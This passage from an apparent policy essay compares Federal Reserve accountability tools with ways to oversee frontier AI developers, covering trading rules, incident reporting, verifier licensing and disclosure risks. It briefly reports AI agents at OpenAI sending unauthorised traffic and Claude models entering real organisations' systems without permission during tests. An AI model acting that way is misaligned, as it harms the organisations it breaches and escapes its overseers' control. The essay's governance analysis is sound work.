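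Reviews do not settle what should happen to the people responsible. Katz and Miran (2024), in *Reform the Federal Reserve's Governance to Deliver Better Monetary Outcomes*, complain that Fed officials can face pressure to resign over personal trading "but not for ruinous policy errors". They would let the president dismiss governors at will, while giving the regional Reserve Banks more influence over interest rates. The complaint is reasonable, but the head of an American AI overseer would already be easy to dismiss. The public would lack good evidence about whether the head deserved dismissal, and an outside review could supply some.

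### Rules on personal holdings

In September 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Robert Kaplan, president of the Dallas Fed, had made several share trades of at least $1 million each in 2020, when the Fed was rescuing financial markets. Eric Rosengren, president of the Boston Fed, had traded shares in property investment trusts. Both soon left their posts, and Rosengren cited his health. The Fed's inspector general later found that neither had broken the trading rules, but that their trades had created the appearance of a conflict of interest.

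The Fed tightened its trading rules for senior officials in 2022. They may no longer buy shares in individual companies, and they must give 45 days' notice of most trades, get approval and keep what they buy for at least a year.

These rules require no target and no control of an instrument, so an AI overseer could adopt most of them immediately. It would need to go further in two respects. First, a model may stay unreleased for months, so an inspector's inside knowledge could still be valuable after 45 days. A complete ban on trading in AI developers and their main suppliers would be safer, and it should cover bets on prediction markets. Second, the Fed lets officials hold diversified funds, but companies that depend heavily on AI make up a large share of the American stock market. If they made up 30% of a fund, an official with $500,000 in it would have $150,000 invested in those companies.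 Officials could avoid this exposure by holding government bonds instead.

Political ties also matter. Katz and Miran proposed banning people from moving between jobs at the White House and the Fed. Miran then joined the Fed's Board in September 2025 while on unpaid leave from a White House job, which suggests that such a ban has to be law to have much effect.

### What AI governance already has

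Gadinis notes that since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to report serious incidents to a state agency within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The 15-day limit is longer than the seven days the Fed has to report to Congress after emergency lending. The Fed's report also serves a different purpose, because it requires the Fed to explain its own actions to legislators. The public will see only an anonymised yearly summary of the California reports, starting in 2027.

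California's 15-day deadline also starts only when a company discovers the incident. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that OpenAI's engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic from the company's agents in May 2026, but did not understand what it meant until an audit in July. The deadline would not have shortened that delay. The incident might not even have counted under the law, because most of its categories require death, injury or a catastrophic risk that has come about.

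Kalkar and colleagues explain that the law California's legislature passed gives outside verifiers until 2028 to earn their state designation. Verifiers have to show expertise, independence and documented methods. Gadinis was therefore premature in writing in September, just after the law passed, that California had "registered the inspectors". A companion bill requires AI auditors to register by 2029. The FRONTIER bill, as introduced in Congress in July, would go further by requiring verifiers licensed through the Commerce Department to assess large developers every six months.

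Britain's AI Security Institute already publishes some of what a central bank's critics would ask for, including its October investigation of what went wrong in one of its own tests in July. The institute disclosed more than the law required, but it chose the questions and investigated itself.

Rosenbacke and colleagues offer a simple standard for judging all these arrangements. Anyone who claims to control a frontier system should provide a named person, a date, a number that someone else can measure, and a way to stop the system that has been used or independently tested. If nobody has used or tested it, they should say so. The Bank of England would pass because it has nine named voters, published meeting dates, a 2% target and an interest rate that it raised in November. California's reporting rule sets a date, but it names nobody and gives no outsider the power to stop a model. The British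 institute publishes dated findings and numbers, but it can't stop a model either.

The paper asks companies to publish these answers voluntarily at first, before contracts or laws give an outsider the power to stop them. It lists fifty older safeguards, from football referees to bank capital rules, and argues that almost all began as one small rule. It acknowledges that these examples are illustrations, not evidence that a rule will work for AI. The list also leaves out small rules that companies abandoned as soon as they became expensive, such as Anthropic's promise to pause training. Three of the paper's four authors disclose that they work on tools for this kind of decision review.

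### Whether disclosure helps attackers and competitors

Developers can object that publishing all this would be dangerous. Criminals might learn what to try from an account of why the overseer blocked a model, and a detailed test report could reveal a valuable training method. Even a short announcement can reveal something. When Anthropic restricted its most capable model in April 2026, rivals and hostile governments learned how quickly a model could find software flaws. Rosenbacke and colleagues concede that a record of decisions can describe a weakness, and that a list of who holds which power shows outsiders whom to pressure.

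Most of these mechanisms require the overseer to disclose little sensitive information. It can tell the public that it blocked a model, who voted for the block and when it will publish the evidence, without revealing how to misuse the model. If the block itself is sensitive, the overseer could tell a few legislators with security clearance immediately and the public a few weeks later. A developer could ask the overseer to withhold a trade secret, but the overseer should make the decision and publish its reason, because companies will be tempted to label embarrassing information a trade secret.

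Secrecy is dangerous too. After OpenAI disclosed what its agents had done, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own tests. It found three cases, and later a fourth, in which Claude models had got into real organisations' systems without permission. Anthropic might have looked much later if OpenAI had kept quiet.

An AI overseer could publish more than a bank supervisor does. Supervisors keep their ratings of banks secret partly because a bad rating could frighten depositors into withdrawing their money. Bad news about an AI developer may hurt its share price, but the developer has no depositors, and its customers have good reason to want the warning.

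### Sorting the mechanisms

The table includes the emergency reports and published overrides described earlier.

| Mechanism | How far it transfers | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Rules on personal holdings | Nearly whole | They need no target, though they should cover AI-heavy funds and prediction markets |
| Outside review after failure | Nearly whole | It needs access to evidence and a law that says when to start |
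| Report to legislators after an emergency order | Nearly whole | It needs a deadline and someone to receive it |
| Public remit | Needs redesign | No single number captures the goal, so ministers could fill the letter with other requests |
| Open letter | Needs redesign | It needs several triggers and figures that the overseer does not produce itself |
| Named votes and reasons | Needs redesign | Companies make many of the decisions, and a president could dismiss American board members for their votes |
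| Delayed release | Needs redesign | Some information stays dangerous long after the rest is harmless |
| Published override | Needs redesign | The government may have to keep its reasons secret |
| Judging officials against one published number | Does not transfer | No available measure is close enough to what the public wants |
| Daily verdict from bond markets | Does not transfer | No market price shows how safe people expect AI to be |
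| Promise to correct a miss with the body's own instrument | Does not transfer | A supervisor can only order a company to act |
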